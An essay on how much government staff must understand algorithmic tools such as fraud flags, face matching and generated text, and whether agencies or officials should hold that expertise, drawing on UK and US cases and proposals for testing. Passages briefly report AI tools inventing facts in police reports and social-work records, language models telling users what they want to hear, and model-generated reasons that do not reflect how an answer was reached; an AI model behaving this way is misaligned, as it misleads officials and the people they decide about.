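# How much government staff must understand about algorithmic tools to use their outputs, and who should supply the expertise

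## What reading an algorithmic output requires

Government agencies use software to help decide whose benefit claim to investigate, which photograph resembles a suspect, whom to house first and what goes into a case file. Such software is an algorithmic tool, which uses rules that somebody wrote or patterns learned from data to turn inputs into outputs that make or support a decision. An output is what the tool produces, such as a score, flag, match, ranking, summary or draft. The user is the official who operates the tool or receives its output first. The decision maker is the official who acts on the output, and may be the same person.

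Officials have disagreed about how broadly to define the term. The wording above is close to the definition in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a template on which public bodies publish details of their tools, confines the term to products that use "complex algorithms". A New York City task force spent its first months, in 2018, failing to agree on a definition. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) reports that one sticking point was whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. The broad definition is the useful one for people affected by these tools because, like a neural network, a simple comparison of two databases can stop a family's money, and one did in Britain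 in 2025.

Whenever an official acts on an algorithmic output, it raises the questions of how much the official must know about the tool and who should supply the knowledge the official lacks. That knowledge could come from the agency's own employees (in-house expertise), from a team of government specialists that serves several agencies (shared technical staff), or from vendors, contractors, auditors and academics working for the agency (outside specialists). Both questions are hard to answer because what counts as understanding the tool depends on the output and the job.

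### Four outputs and how they go wrong

A risk score estimates how likely something is. In the 2010s Santa Clara County, California, developed the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, which used data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people would cost public services the most in the coming year, so that they could be housed first. But cost can differ from need. Levy and colleagues point out that a young person who costs little now may suffer more over the long run. This is how risk scores typically go wrong, because a score can be accurate about something slightly different from what the official cares about.

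A fraud flag marks a case for investigation. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit, normally only to UK residents. In August 2025 it began a large exercise using Home Office travel data. It opened enquiries into claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks and immediately suspended their payments. The data record intended travel, so a person who cancels a trip can still appear to have left. A person who flies out of Northern Ireland and returns over the land border from Ireland can appear never to have come back. These are false positives, cases that a tool flags even though they lack the feature it looks for. According to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, 38% of the matches turned out to be ineligible claimants. Another 59%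 were eligible or were dropped after staff found evidence of a job in the UK.

A face match is a suggestion that two photographs show the same person. British police compare stills from CCTV or phones with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, tested the software then in use. The main result in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) is that the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches. That figure applies only when the person's photograph is in the database, because otherwise every face the software returns belongs to somebody else.

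The number of such faces returned depends on the threshold, the degree of similarity below which the software returns nothing. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 after learning that wrong suggestions were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The change reduced the bias considerably, but it also cut the share of searches that produced any potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. An officer needs to know the threshold to fully understand what "potential match" means.

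Generated text, such as a summary or a draft, can present invented facts in fluent prose. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report about a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv for the local group that advises on safety at public events. The group had already advised against admitting away fans eight days before it was due to consider the report, which was meant to support a fresh look. The report cited an earlier fixture between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, says in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the force's chief constable denied any use of AI in preparing the report, while another interviewee traced the fixture to a search with Microsoft Copilot. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable later conceded the use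 of AI in a letter to MPs. He had lacked even the basic knowledge that a tool had produced the sentence.

Social workers in Britain now use AI tools that transcribe and write up their conversations. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's briefing that draws on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. This kind of error is harder to check than an invented football match, because hardly anyone except the people who were in the room can catch it.

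### Four jobs around one tool

Police face search involves four separate jobs that people often treat as one. The Home Office bought the software, and the National Physical Laboratory tested whether it works. A specially trained operator runs the search and compares the returned images by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and weighs it with the rest of the evidence. Whether "the police understand the tool" depends on which of these jobs is meant.

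Staff who operate a tool need to know what inputs it can handle, what its settings do, what a bad result looks like and when to stop and ask. The investigating officer, who decides what to do with the output, can know less about the software but needs to know what a match means, how often matches are wrong, what else could confirm or refute this one, and what the law requires before an arrest. Under the Home Office rules, a match counts as intelligence and never as evidence, and officers must look for corroboration before they act.

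Testing is the technical job, and someone who has never interviewed a suspect can do it. The tester needs a set of cases with known answers and enough statistics to interpret the results, and must break those results down by group and setting. The work continues after launch. NIST's *Appendix A*, the US standards institute's list of tasks around an AI system, includes monitoring a tool in operation and tracking the errors that people report.

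A buyer must understand the agency's problem and the market, and have enough of the tester's knowledge to write a contract that secures test results, a right to run more tests and notice of changes to the tool. An accuracy figure alone may be of very little use, as the arithmetic below shows.

The Administrative Conference of the United States gives separate advice on choosing, using and evaluating tools that search old regulations for errors and redundancies. It recommends that agencies compare building, borrowing and buying a tool. It also says that the people who use the tool should be trained in its capabilities and risks, while decision makers should "carefully assess the output before relying on it".

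### Three depths of knowledge

Three kinds of knowledge are relevant to reading an algorithmic output. The first is how the model is built, including its type, the data behind it and the weight each variable carries. The second is how the tool performs and fails on the agency's own cases. The third is the subject matter of the case, such as benefit law, child protection or what a forged payslip looks like.

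The child benefit exercise is a good test of what depth of understanding staff need, because the rule it applied, "absent for more than 12 weeks", is easy for anyone to grasp. In the 2024 pilot, experienced compliance staff looked up each matched claimant in the payroll tax records before contacting them, and dropped 12% of the matches because the person evidently still had a job in Britain. Reading those records took judgement, because staff had to allow for gaps in pay, for occupational pensions, and for company directors, whose payroll entries are weak evidence of where they live. When the experienced staff were not available for the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after it had stopped the payments.

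The rollout also covered five years of absences, whereas the pilot had covered the previous 12 months. HMRC noticed the difference only after the rollout had begun. An engineer with access to the matching code might have spotted the five-year window, but could have read all of the code without learning about the Irish land border.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, shows how an agency can assess a model's performance without examining its inner workings. DWP uses a machine learning model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared two figures for each group of claimants: the share of requests that the model marked as high risk, and the share of those that staff then confirmed as fraudulent. Both were higher among people under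 35 than among those aged 35 to 44, as one would hope if the model is tracking real fraud. For some other age groups, the model referred more requests but a smaller share of the referrals proved correct. DWP decided to retrain the model. This method requires only a record of decided cases, but it depends on staff judgments that may be mistaken, since "confirmed" means that an employee turned the request down.

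DWP's staff use only their knowledge of the case. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model outputs a probability of fraud, but the employee who decides never sees it. The employee also isn't told that a model made the referral, and the department mixes in a control group of other requests. The record lists "required training" as "N/A". Withholding this information protects claimants from an employee who would trust the score too much. But it also prevents the employee from taking extra care with referrals from an age group where the model does badly, so somebody else in the department has to address that weakness.

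### What a fraud flag is worth

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. When an official opens a flagged claim, how likely is it to be fraudulent?

About 15% of the claims the tool flags are fraudulent, though many people would guess something near 90%. The tool flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 5% of the 99,000 honest ones, which is 4,950. The official's queue therefore holds 5,850 claims, and most of them are honest because there were so many more honest claims at the start.

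Now let the fraud rate fall to 0.2% and leave the tool exactly as it was.

| | Fraud rate 1% | Fraud rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,950 | 4,990 |
| All flagged claims | 5,850 | 5,170 |
| Share of flags that are fraud | 15.4% | 3.5% |

For every fraud in the queue, staff now trouble nearly 28 honest claimants, up from between five and six. A vendor could truthfully call the tool "95% accurate" in both columns, because it sorts about 95,000 of the 100,000 claims correctly in each.

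In general, if r is the fraud rate, c the share of fraud that the tool catches and w the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are fraud = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × w).

Staff can do this calculation in their heads by multiplying the odds of fraud before the flag by c ÷ w, which here is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and 1 to 499 become 18 to 499. Statisticians call c the tool's recall, and the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent its precision. The UK government suggests that agencies might publish both.

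So the official needed three facts: how common fraud is among the claims the tool screens, how much of it the tool catches, and how often it flags honest people. The official also needed to know enough about claims to tell the 900 fraudulent ones from the 4,950 honest ones. None of this required understanding the model's internals, since the calculation is the same for a neural network, a three-line rule or a clerk with a checklist. Knowing the internals may help a specialist predict when the rates will change, but it cannot replace measuring them.

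The fraud rate is the fact most likely to be missing, and the published figures are easy to misuse. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments at 3.2% of benefit spending. That figure is a share of money across all benefits and includes honest mistakes, so it would be wrong to use it in the formula as the share of claims that are fraudulent. A random sample of the claims in question gives a much better estimate, and DWP's control group can serve as one. DWP describes its advances model as around three times more effective than random selection, but that ratio alone does not show what share of flagged claims are fraudulent. The share would be about 3% if 1% of all claims were fraudulent and about 60% if 20% were, and an official ought to treat those two queues very differently.

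Precision also depends on the whole procedure, so it can change when the procedure does. In the child benefit pilot, which included an early payroll check, 61% of the enquiries that HMRC opened ended in a finding of ineligibility. HMRC took that as support for suspending payments immediately. The rollout kept the immediate suspensions but dropped the early check. On the National Audit Office's own measure, which also counts the cases that payroll checks removed, the ineligible share fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. The auditors caution that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone.

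### Automation bias and explainability

Officials may know that a flag is right 15% of the time and still not act accordingly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a bad face match and detained her for 11 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that she was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. That was plain evidence against the match, but an arrest record cannot prove what the officers were thinking, so researchers study the bias by experiment.

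A numerical score can make an output easier to misread. In Florida, a man was arrested after what Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* describes as a "93 percent match"; prosecutors filed no charges. Face-matching software scores how alike two images are, not the chance that the man in the photograph committed the crime. That chance depends, as with the fraud flag, on how many other people could have produced the same score.

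Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a tool produced a particular output. It is easier to achieve when somebody wrote the rules down than when the model learned them from data. A good explanation gives the official somewhere to start checking, but it does not give the error rate. HMRC could have told every claimant that it had selected them because travel data showed them leaving the country and not returning within 12 weeks. That explanation would have been clear and complete, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether the family that had come home over the Irish border was still entitled to the money.

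## The view that anyone who acts on an output must understand the tool

One view is that nobody should act on an output without knowing what the tool can do and what its failure modes are, meaning the recurring ways it goes wrong, such as missing certain cases or inventing facts. The rule would cover both the operator who runs a face search and the detective who makes the arrest. Some governments have written versions of it into their rules. AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of what AI systems do and where they fail, helps, but a benefits officer could have it and still not know that travel data miss people who come home over the Irish land border.

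Among legal scholars, Tillipman comes closest to stating the view outright. She argues in *Abdicated Judgment* that US administrative law presupposes a human decision maker who understands the basis for a decision and can explain it. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) wants agencies to train staff in the known limitations of language models and to use the models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work.

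Unions and civil-rights groups ask agencies to provide training, which is slightly different from requiring everyone who acts on an output to understand the tool. AFGE's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a survey in which local leaders of the union, which represents US federal employees, were unsure how their agencies were using AI and wanted more training. The union also welcomed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which promised federal workers enough training to understand the technology's "benefits, risks, and limitations" for their jobs. The Leadership Conference's *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023), from a coalition of more than 240 civil-rights organisations, also supports training for staff who buy or use AI, but places the duty to understand a system's limitations on the agency. So fewer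 groups hold the strict view than the general enthusiasm for training might suggest.

Hardly any of these people ask for engineering knowledge. Tillipman says contracting officials need not become technologists, but she wants them to be able to read a tool's rationale, trace it to the bids and the published criteria, and revise or reject it. Ascher's list of limitations includes language models' tendency to invent facts and tell users what they want to hear. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) goes further and raises an objection about a model's internals, that an agency cannot know which factors the model weighed or how heavily.

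### The power to overrule

Agencies often defend a tool by pointing to human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can check, correct or overrule it. The first argument for the view is that this defence fails if the person doesn't understand the tool:

1. To overrule a bad output, an official must first suspect that it is bad.
2. An official who doesn't know how the tool fails will often find good and bad outputs indistinguishable.
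3. That official will either accept everything or overrule at random, and neither protects anyone.

A hypothetical example shows how much it can help to know where a tool does badly. Suppose a tool decides 90 of 100 cases correctly, and an official working alone would decide 80 correctly. If the official overrules the tool whenever they disagree, the number of correct decisions falls to 80. Suppose also that ten of the cases are of a kind where the tool gets only five right, while the official would get eight. An official who knows this can decide those ten and leave the rest to the tool. The total is then 85 + 8 = 93 correct decisions, more than either would reach alone.

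In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). A federal court later found the cancellations unlawful. According to the ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a DOGE employee named Justin Fox used ChatGPT to review grants that NEH's own staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He gave it a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He did not define the term or know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old Boston Pops concerts and for a museum of ornamental metalwork. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

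Fox had the power to overrule the tool's outputs and did not use it. NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, wanted to overrule some of them but could not. He told DOGE that some of the rationales showed no connection to DEI and that those grants should continue, but Fox and a colleague rejected his advice.

McDonald's case counts against the view, because he recognised bad outputs while knowing nothing about the tool, not even that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He could recognise them because each verdict came with a sentence that someone who knew the humanities could judge. An official who receives only a risk score has no such sentence to judge and so depends much more on knowing how the tool fails.

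### Reasons an official can defend

A government that takes away a benefit or a contract owes the person a reason. In US federal law, much of this duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* describes forcing policymakers to write down their reasoning as one of the act's principal features. On this view, someone must also be able to answer if the person disputes the reason. An official who can only repeat the output cannot do so, and therefore must know what the output is based on.

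In 2016, Arkansas hired a software company to automate its assessments of disabled patients. According to the Regulatory Review, the algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". An official who had to explain that reason to the patient would probably have noticed the mistake.

Tillipman gives the example of an official who must choose a contractor but is short of staff and time. The official receives a fifty-page evaluation from an AI tool, finds no apparent errors and adopts it. When a losing bidder sues, the official can repeat the tool's ratings but can't show how anyone weighed quality against price. Courts let officials who choose contractors rely on evaluators' work, but require an independent rationale and object when an agency merely "parrots back" the strengths and weaknesses of the bids.

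Generated text makes the problem harder to see, because a long written rationale used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought it through. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes how an agency could use a language model to answer every public comment on a proposed rule without any official reading even the best comments in full. Asking the model for its reasons does not reliably solve the problem, because the reasons it generates may not be how it reached its answer.

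In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese offers a rival account of what a good reason is. He argues that an agency can justify relying on a tool by validating it, which means showing that it performs as intended and serves a justified objective. If a tool demonstrably does better than people, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. He limits the argument to tasks where a track record is possible. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can build a track record by counting how often a chatbot gets the ozone limit right.

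Coglianese has a strong point about repeatable tasks, but validation shows only that a system has a good record, not why it picked out a particular claimant. A good record may be an excellent reason for the agency to use the system, but the claimant can't rebut it with evidence such as a payslip. To give the claimant a reason they can contest, an official has to know the grounds for the individual output.

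### *Morgan v. United States*

The classic American authority on what a decision maker must know is *Morgan v. United States* (Hughes, 1936). In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their arguments, and that everything he knew came from talking to his staff. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the Supreme Court, said that "the one who decides must hear" and held that the agents were entitled to prove their allegations and that the order would be void if they did.

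The duty was personal. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument, but that was not enough to uphold the order, because the Secretary, who had allegedly heard nothing, was the one who took responsibility for it. If a model takes the place of the staff, any official who signs off on its score seems to breach the same duty.

The next paragraph of the opinion supports the opposing view. Hughes wrote that an examiner may take the evidence and "competent subordinates" may sift and analyse it. The Secretary must then "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies the findings. Someone who thinks that officials need not understand their tools can treat the tool as another subordinate and argue that the official may weigh its output without repeating the work.

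*Morgan* only partly supports either side. Hughes tied the duty to a statute that required a "full hearing", and he contrasted fixing rates with ordinary executive action, so the case does not directly govern a fraud flag or a police search. Two years later, in the same dispute, the US Supreme Court voided the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) because there had been no such hearing. As an analogy, though, *Morgan* puts a burden on people who compare a tool to a subordinate. Hughes assumed that the subordinates were competent, but somebody has to establish that a tool is reliable, and an official can hardly appraise a score without some idea of how often it is wrong.

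### Unexplained models in court

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), which Notice & Comment quotes, a federal appeals court considering an agency's use of computer modeling insisted that final responsibility for a policy decision stay "with the agency rather than the computer". That requirement makes the agency answerable for the decision but doesn't establish how much its staff must know about the model.

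An agency that leaves its method unexplained can be ordered to produce the material behind its decision, as happened in the NEH litigation. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon found that the court could not review a decision without the material that had informed it, and ordered the government to produce the rest. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the DOGE staff admitted in testimony that they did not understand their own ChatGPT-based method.

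But McMahon's final ruling rested on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority over the grants, not on that admission. The government would still have lost if Fox had been an expert on language models and had used ChatGPT for the same purpose. The case is therefore weak evidence that courts will require officials to understand a tool, though it is good evidence that they will insist on seeing how an agency used one.

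### Responsibility

The third argument starts from the ordinary idea that we blame people for a mistake only if they could have known better. An official who doesn't know how a tool fails could not have known that a particular output was bad. The vendor can say that it only supplied a recommendation and that the official made the decision. The person harmed then has nobody to hold responsible. Requiring the official to understand the tool is meant to prevent this.

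In the NEH case, the government's lawyers suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it" and held that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument".

This result damages the simple form of the argument. The court held the government responsible even though the officials did not understand what they were using, so legal responsibility evidently doesn't require understanding. The argument is stronger as a claim about personal blame. Fox chose the tool and wrote the question, and he could have tested it on a few dozen grants before relying on it. Ignorance doesn't excuse people who could easily have corrected it. This reasoning is much weaker for a clerk who receives a flag from a system that somebody else bought. The DWP employees who review requests for benefit advances aren't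 told when a model has made the referral, and it would be absurd to blame them for what it misses.

### Laboratory tests and actuarial tables

Officials already rely on many tools they could not rebuild. Probation officers act on drug tests without knowing the chemistry, and pensions officials use life expectancy tables they could not derive. It may seem odd to demand more understanding from someone who uses software.

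The reply is that these officials do know, or ought to know, what their instruments' results mean. A probation officer should know that a quick drug screen can react to some cold medicines and that a laboratory can confirm the result with a more exact test. A pensions official knows that a life table describes a group and does not predict when any one member will die. The comparison therefore refutes the demand for engineering knowledge, which few people make, but not the demand for knowledge of how a tool can fail.

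Tillipman adds that an official can question human evaluators, ask them to clarify an ambiguous judgment and send them back to reconsider, but a vendor's licence may prevent the agency from examining how its tool reached a result.

Still, the comparison partly holds. Many officials could not state the error rate of the drug test they use, and this is tolerable because someone competent has measured it and set the procedure accordingly. The same could be true of a tool that does one narrow, stable job, but not of asking a chatbot whether a metalwork museum relates to DEI. That question had no agreed right answer, nobody had measured the chatbot's error rate, and there was no second test.

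A related objection is that human minds are opaque too. The Regulatory Review gives the example of environmental officials who might consider cost when setting an air quality standard, although the law forbids it. Courts can't observe the officials' reasoning, so they review the procedure instead. The essay replies that agencies can't avoid using people but can avoid using AI, and that staff swear an oath and have whistleblower protections. The first point is fair, but the second is weak because an oath doesn't reveal anyone's motives, though whistleblowers sometimes do.

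### When the model is too complex

The demand may be impossible to meet. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023), a civil-liberties group, cites a study in which graduate-level computer scientists tried to identify the risks of an AI system and judged poorly who was at risk, what the harms were and what caused them. If they struggled, a benefits officer with a full caseload might have little chance of succeeding.

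That study was about foreseeing the risks of a whole system, which is harder than learning a list of known failures compiled by someone else. But some tools have no such list, or their errors follow no pattern an official could learn. Ascher's answer is that a model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency can't practicably tell whether its output is accurate.

That answer is coherent, but it can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose the official in the invented example above could not recognise the ten difficult cases. Accepting every output would then give 90 correct decisions, and doing without the tool would give 80, so a strict duty to understand would leave ten more people with a wrong decision. Someone who holds the view can reply that those ten matter less than everyone's ability to get a reason and contest it. That may be right when the police are deciding whom to arrest, but it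 is much less convincing when an agency is only deciding which files to read first.

### Who gets the blame

A duty to understand is also convenient for managers. A department can buy a poor tool, give its staff an hour of training and have each of them sign a form saying they understand it. If the tool fails, the department can point to the signed forms. The scholar Ben Green makes a similar complaint about oversight policies in general. The staff most exposed are those least able to refuse. Tillipman describes a federal contracting workforce that is smaller, more junior and less experienced than it used to be, and that works under severe time pressure with few AI experts.

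*Morgan* helps somewhat here, because Hughes put the duty on the Secretary at the top of the department, not on the examiner who took the evidence. But in a benefits office, the decision-maker is often junior. The fairest version of the view would make officials answerable only for failure modes that the agency had disclosed, and only if they had time to check the output and authority to reject it. Without that authority, an official can be held answerable for someone else's decision. For example, the letters cancelling the NEH grants went out over McDonald's name, but he had not typed it himself.

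## The view that the agency must understand the tool, not each official

The opposing view makes the agency responsible for understanding the tool. Specialists test it, set limits on its use and monitor it after launch. Frontline staff follow procedures that the specialists have tested, and contribute what they know about the case. A benefits officer would need to know how to read a payroll record and when to send a flag back, but could leave the error rate to the specialists. Responsibility would rest with the government that chose the tool, as the court ruled in the NEH case.

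### What one caseworker cannot see

Some facts about a tool are visible only across many cases. Suppose a change in the data raises a tool's error rate from 10% to 15%. An officer who handles 40 outputs a month would see about six errors instead of four, a difference that chance alone often produces. An agency that handles 10,000 would have about 1,500 errors instead of 1,000. The officer also sees only the cases that the tool sends. If a fraud model misses every case of a certain kind, the officer won't see any of them, even if they know how the model works.

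Even an official who spotted a problem could rarely fix it. Police chiefs set the threshold for face matches, and detectives have to use it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They want someone with authority over the tool to correct it, rather than leaving caseworkers to correct the assessments one at a time.

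Understanding a tool at the agency level also takes less work, because one good test serves every officer who uses it. An agency that relies on each officer's understanding must repeat the training whenever somebody joins or the vendor updates the tool.

*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) adds a legal reason. Courts step in occasionally and look at individual errors, while an agency's internal rules shape what its staff do every day. Repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to fix the US disability insurance programme, for example, and Haim thinks agencies' own efforts to improve accuracy have often done better. He wants agencies to structure how staff use an output, not merely require that a person stay involved. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) likewise says an organisation has to design, document and support oversight, with more formal checks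 where the risk to people is high.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has made the best-known argument for shifting the burden of understanding the tool from individual officials to the agency. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws in them.

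First, people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Officials are supposed to overrule bad outputs and leave good ones alone, but in experiments people often do the reverse, and training has not reliably corrected this. Working conditions make the job harder. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green observes that the people who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

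The second flaw follows from the first. Requiring a person to oversee a tool makes it acceptable to use one that is too unreliable to decide alone. If that person can't catch the tool's errors, the public is still subject to an unreliable tool but has a false sense of security, and the vendor and the agency can blame the overseer when it goes wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often officials catch errors and how often they overrule good outputs. Suppose that ten of every 100 outputs are wrong and an official catches one error in five, which helps two people. If the official also wrongly overrules two of the 90 good outputs, the gain disappears. Green can accept that oversight sometimes helps. He needs to show only that governments count on that help without measuring it, and he is plainly right about many of them.

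Lawmakers continue to pass such policies. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement". Under a Kentucky law from the same year, human review depends on the risk or the use. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes keeping a person in the loop as fast becoming US policymakers' default answer.

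### Institutional review

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm is appropriate for that kind of decision and that evidence supports the human oversight it proposes. For example, an agency that planned to have caseworkers check a risk score would have to show that caseworkers catch the score's mistakes. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. Monitoring would continue after adoption.

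This proposal does not rule out relying on frontline judgement. An agency that could show that trained caseworkers caught most of a tool's errors would pass that part of Green's test. His disagreement with people who want every official to understand the tool is therefore largely about evidence, since he wants proof that such understanding works as a remedy.

The public approval stage is harder to defend. A city council may reject a good tool because of a newspaper story, or approve a bad one because nobody on the council can follow the statistics. Delay also harms people if the existing process makes more mistakes than the tool would. Much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist before launch, because nobody has watched the agency's staff use the tool on its own cases.

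### Prospective benchmarking

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed a way to collect that evidence. They had helped lead a study of AI in US federal agencies and had found little serious testing. Their method, prospective benchmarking, resembles a medical trial:

1. When the agency introduces a tool, it reserves a random set of incoming cases. Because chance picks them, they should resemble the rest.
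2. Staff decide the reserved cases in the old way, with the tool switched off or its output hidden.
3. Staff decide the other cases with the tool.
4. The agency compares the two sets. It looks at accuracy, bias and the time taken, and at whether the tool introduces errors of its own.
5. The agency repeats the exercise as claimants, staff and circumstances change, and uses the results to correct the tool or withdraw it.

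At the time, the Social Security Administration had a program called Insight that flagged possible errors in draft decisions on disability benefits. Engstrom and Ho suggested switching it off for a random set of cases. They contrasted this with how the agency had assessed another tool, which grouped similar cases. The agency had compared branches that volunteered to use that tool with branches that refused, so any improvement could have come from keener managers in the branches that volunteered.

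Benchmarking suits the view that the agency, rather than each official, should understand the tool, because it works even if a vendor keeps the tool's internals secret. It also lets the agency measure automation bias, by checking whether staff who see the tool's output keep repeating mistakes that staff working without it avoid. The staff working without it stay in practice at deciding cases unaided and could take over if the tool failed.

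The method can go wrong in several ways. Staff who have worked with Insight may come to look only for the errors it flags, even when it is switched off, and their agreement with it will then look like proof that it works. Engstrom and Ho would therefore include reviewers with long experience from before the tool arrived. Staff who fear for their jobs may try unusually hard on the reserved cases, and staff who like the tool may make less effort, so Engstrom and Ho suggest that reviewers work in teams. The old way of deciding also produces errors, so when staff and the tool disagree, somebody has to find out which was right, perhaps by investigating the case more thoroughly.

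The control group that DWP mixes in with its model's referrals does only part of this job. Employees don't see the model's scores, so the control group can't show whether seeing one would change their decisions.

### How many cases to reserve

Engstrom and Ho left the number of reserved cases open, but a standard formula gives a starting point. If p is the error rate the agency expects and e is the margin of error it will accept, then for 95% confidence

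cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e².

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.0004 = 864.4, so the agency needs 865 cases. If it drew many samples of this size, about 95% would give an error rate within two percentage points of the true rate.

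This number barely changes with the size of the agency. An agency with 100,000 cases a year would reserve less than 1% of them, and one with ten million would need to reserve no more cases than that. But a small office with 2,000 cases a year would need to reserve about 604, or 30% of them, even after a correction for its size.

But 865 cases answer only one rather modest question, and the others cost more:

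| What the agency wants to know, to within two points | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One error rate near 10% | 865 |
| The difference between two error rates near 10%, with and without the tool | 1,729 in each set |
| An error rate near 10% for a group that makes up a tenth of claimants | About 8,650 in total |
| The share of fraud that a tool catches, if it catches about 90% and 1% of claims are fraudulent | About 86,500 in total |

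The second row is the proposal's main comparison, and it needs twice as many cases per set because both error rates are uncertain. The number in the last row is so large because only one claim in a hundred provides any information about missed fraud. An agency can reduce the last two numbers by sampling more heavily from the group it is worried about, or from claims where fraud is more likely, and then weighting the results. This work is routine, but the agency needs to have a statistician to do it.

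### Oversight beyond the single decision

*Rethinking the Loop* applies the same thinking to public benefits. The Center for Democracy & Technology published it with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a project that supports people fighting technology-driven benefit cuts, after a workshop with officials, advocates, experts and benefit recipients. The title refers to the "human in the loop", the person who checks each output. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people to have a say at six stages:

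- when the agency examines how the benefits programme works now
- when it defines the problem and considers solutions
- when it buys the tool
- during building and testing
- before final approval
- throughout the tool's use

Much of this work involves watching for patterns. If caseworkers suddenly overrule a tool less often, senior staff should find out why, since the tool may have improved or the caseworkers may have given up. The people who investigate need technical advice from someone other than the vendor. The agency should also involve recipients, because they know things it doesn't. Someone whose file the software has matched to a stranger's record will recognise the mistake at once.

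Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban still want frontline caseworkers to know which factors produced an output, how the tool weighted them, how certain the output is and what bugs the tool has. They concede that nobody yet knows what training for this should look like. They also cite Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, which is odd because Green's article is about the flaws of human oversight.

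Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban base their recommendations on experience and existing research, and nobody has tested whether an agency that follows all six stages makes fewer mistakes. They expect the cost of the scheme to reduce the savings that lead agencies to buy these tools, and they advise agencies without the staff for long-term oversight to be extremely cautious about buying one.

### A Dutch welfare tool

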